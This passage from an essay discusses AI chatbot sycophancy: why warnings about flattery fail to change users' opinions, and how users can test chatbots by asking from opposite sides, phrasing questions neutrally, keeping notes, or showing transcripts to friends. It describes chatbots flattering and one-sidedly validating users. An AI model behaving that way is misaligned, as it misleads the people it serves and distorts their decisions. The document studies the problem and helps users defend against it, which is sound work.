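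A second possibility is that people accept the warning but think it applies to everyone else. Psychologists call this the *third-person effect*. Dan Jurafsky, who co-wrote both the label experiment and the earlier experiments on quarrels, described something like it in a news report from Stanford (2026). He said that users know models flatter them but don't realize that the flattery is making them more self-centered and "more morally dogmatic". That would explain why trust fell but opinions didn't. Researchers could easily check this by asking people who have read the warning how much the chatbot swayed them and how much it would sway an average user. The label experiment didn't include those questions among its main measures.

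Perhaps the warnings were too general for people to apply to their own conversation. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note that researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with false claims, praising excessively or withholding criticism. A banner about agreement may lead a user to look for open agreement and not notice that the chatbot has withheld criticism. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* reports that the chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' study rarely told users outright that they were right, and affirmed them indirectly in neutral, academic language. Someone told to expect validation might not recognize it in such a reply.

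However, Orchinik and Rand found that a more specific warning, which told people which position the chatbot would argue for, worked about as well as the general one (reductions of 3.5 and 3.2 points). Both estimates are uncertain by more than 3 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage for the specific warning. Naming the chatbot's side is also less specific than pointing to the sentence where it flatters the user.

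The label experiment's results also fit a simpler explanation, that a warning doesn't supply what the chatbot left out. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely than the rest to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's perspective. Suppose the woman has quarreled with her brother and sees a banner warning that the chatbot may be taking her side. She can think less of the chatbot at once, but to think less of her own conduct she needs to consider what her brother would say, which is in neither the banner nor the chatbot's reply. In an argument about housing policy, by contrast, people can often think of the other side's arguments themselves.

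If this is right, warnings should work much better when something also prompts the user to consider the missing side. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the model so that it includes several perspectives or asks questions before validating the user. That would change the replies without making people better at judging them. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, even a user who correctly applied her suspicion to every reply sometimes became sure of a falsehood.

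### Testing the chatbot

Users can also test the chatbot themselves, most directly by asking again from the opposite side. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who did this by posing as someone else. Others tested the chatbot on things they could already judge, such as the quality of their own writing, and checked whether its praise was excessive.

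For TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, a journalist informally tested ChatGPT by giving it opposite opinions in separate conversations. It agreed with "part of that" when told that social media had made people happier, and answered "Broadly, yes" when told that social media had made people lonelier. The journalist thought it had leaned slightly toward each opinion without giving way to either. But a model can also favor one side regardless of the user's opinion, so the second answer may be closer to what ChatGPT would have said to anyone.

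One pair of answers is weak evidence, because chatbots vary their replies. Suppose an honest chatbot recommends leaving a job in 70% of conversations, whatever the user hopes to hear. In any one pair, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that it will seem to flatter the user, by advising her to leave when she says she wants to leave and to stay when she says she wants to stay. The chance of this happening in three pairs in a row is under 1%, so it is worth repeating the test a few times. She should start a new conversation each time, turn off any memory of earlier ones, and change only the leaning she states.

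This test checks the chatbot's output. It can show the woman that the enthusiasm was worthless as evidence, but she may still be as convinced as before. Writing the opposite case could change her mind whatever the chatbot says, because she would have to think of reasons to stay.

She could also ask the chatbot a question instead of stating an opinion it can agree with. *Ask don't tell*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, compared how models respond to questions and to statements of opinion. Models were substantially more sycophantic in response to the statements, and more so when the user sounded more certain or wrote in the first person. By these results, "I'm convinced I should leave" is about the worst way for the woman to begin, and "Should someone in this position leave?" is much better.

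Dubois and colleagues then had the models turn statements into questions before answering. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the models not to be sycophantic. Developers could build this step in so that users wouldn't need to remember it.

These tests also measured only what models produce, not whether people end up with better opinions. The facts that come with a neutral question can also slant it. If the woman mentions her boredom and her savings but leaves out her pension, she has told the chatbot what she hopes to hear, and the answer will be one-sided even if it isn't tailored to please her. Rephrasing also doesn't help her recognize flattery, but it makes flattery less likely, which may be more useful.

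### Keeping a record

Writing down an opinion before opening the chatbot gives a person a more reliable record than memory to compare with her later opinion. It doesn't seem to keep the opinion from changing. All of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants recorded their attitude first, and those who weren't warned about intent still moved by 13 points within minutes. Because everyone recorded an attitude first, we can't tell whether they would have moved further without doing so. Only the researchers compared the two answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing their own earlier answer would have made people notice the change or reconsider it.

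In a useful note, the woman would write down how sure she is, why, and what would change her mind. If she writes 50% on Monday evening and is at 95% by bedtime, she will know that something made her more confident, but not whether it was the praise, the reasons or the time at which she wrote. She should keep the note out of the chat, because a chatbot that reads it can use it to agree with her.

People can use a record of who wrote what to answer the narrower question of where the content came from. Participants in *The AI Memory Gap* most often got this wrong after putting the chatbot's ideas into their own words. A transcript would have corrected those mistakes only for people who checked it, and the participants were too confident to see a need. Memory for labels is also unreliable. Nearly 30% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's unlabeled group later remembered an AI label that hadn't been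 there.

A safer approach would be to mark each reason in one's notes as "mine", "the chatbot's" or "both" while its source is still obvious. The interviews in *Reactive Writers* are somewhat encouraging, since a replay of the session helped one writer see how far the assistant had steered the essay. But interviews don't measure accuracy, and they can't show whether people who keep such records judge more accurately where their reasons came from, or hold sounder opinions, than people who don't.

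### Giving the transcript to someone else

The woman's friend could read the conversation and may judge the praise better than the woman does, if Vonk's findings about flattery apply to chatbots. The labeling studies tested whether outside readers can recognize sycophancy in text, but not whether the user then believes the reader or changes her mind.

A friend may also want to please the woman, so it helps if the friend reads the transcript before hearing what the woman hopes to do, although the transcript reveals most of that. When no friend is available, the woman can try to read her own reasons as if a stranger had sent them. In Trouche and colleagues' experiments, this made people more critical of both their good and bad arguments.

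Friends and automatic classifiers are also limited by seeing only one transcript. They can judge whether the chatbot supported leaving too warmly or gave one-sided reasons, but they can't tell what it would have said to a woman who wanted to stay. If the friend also gets a conversation in which the woman pretended to lean toward staying, she can compare the two replies and check whether each uses the word "brave".
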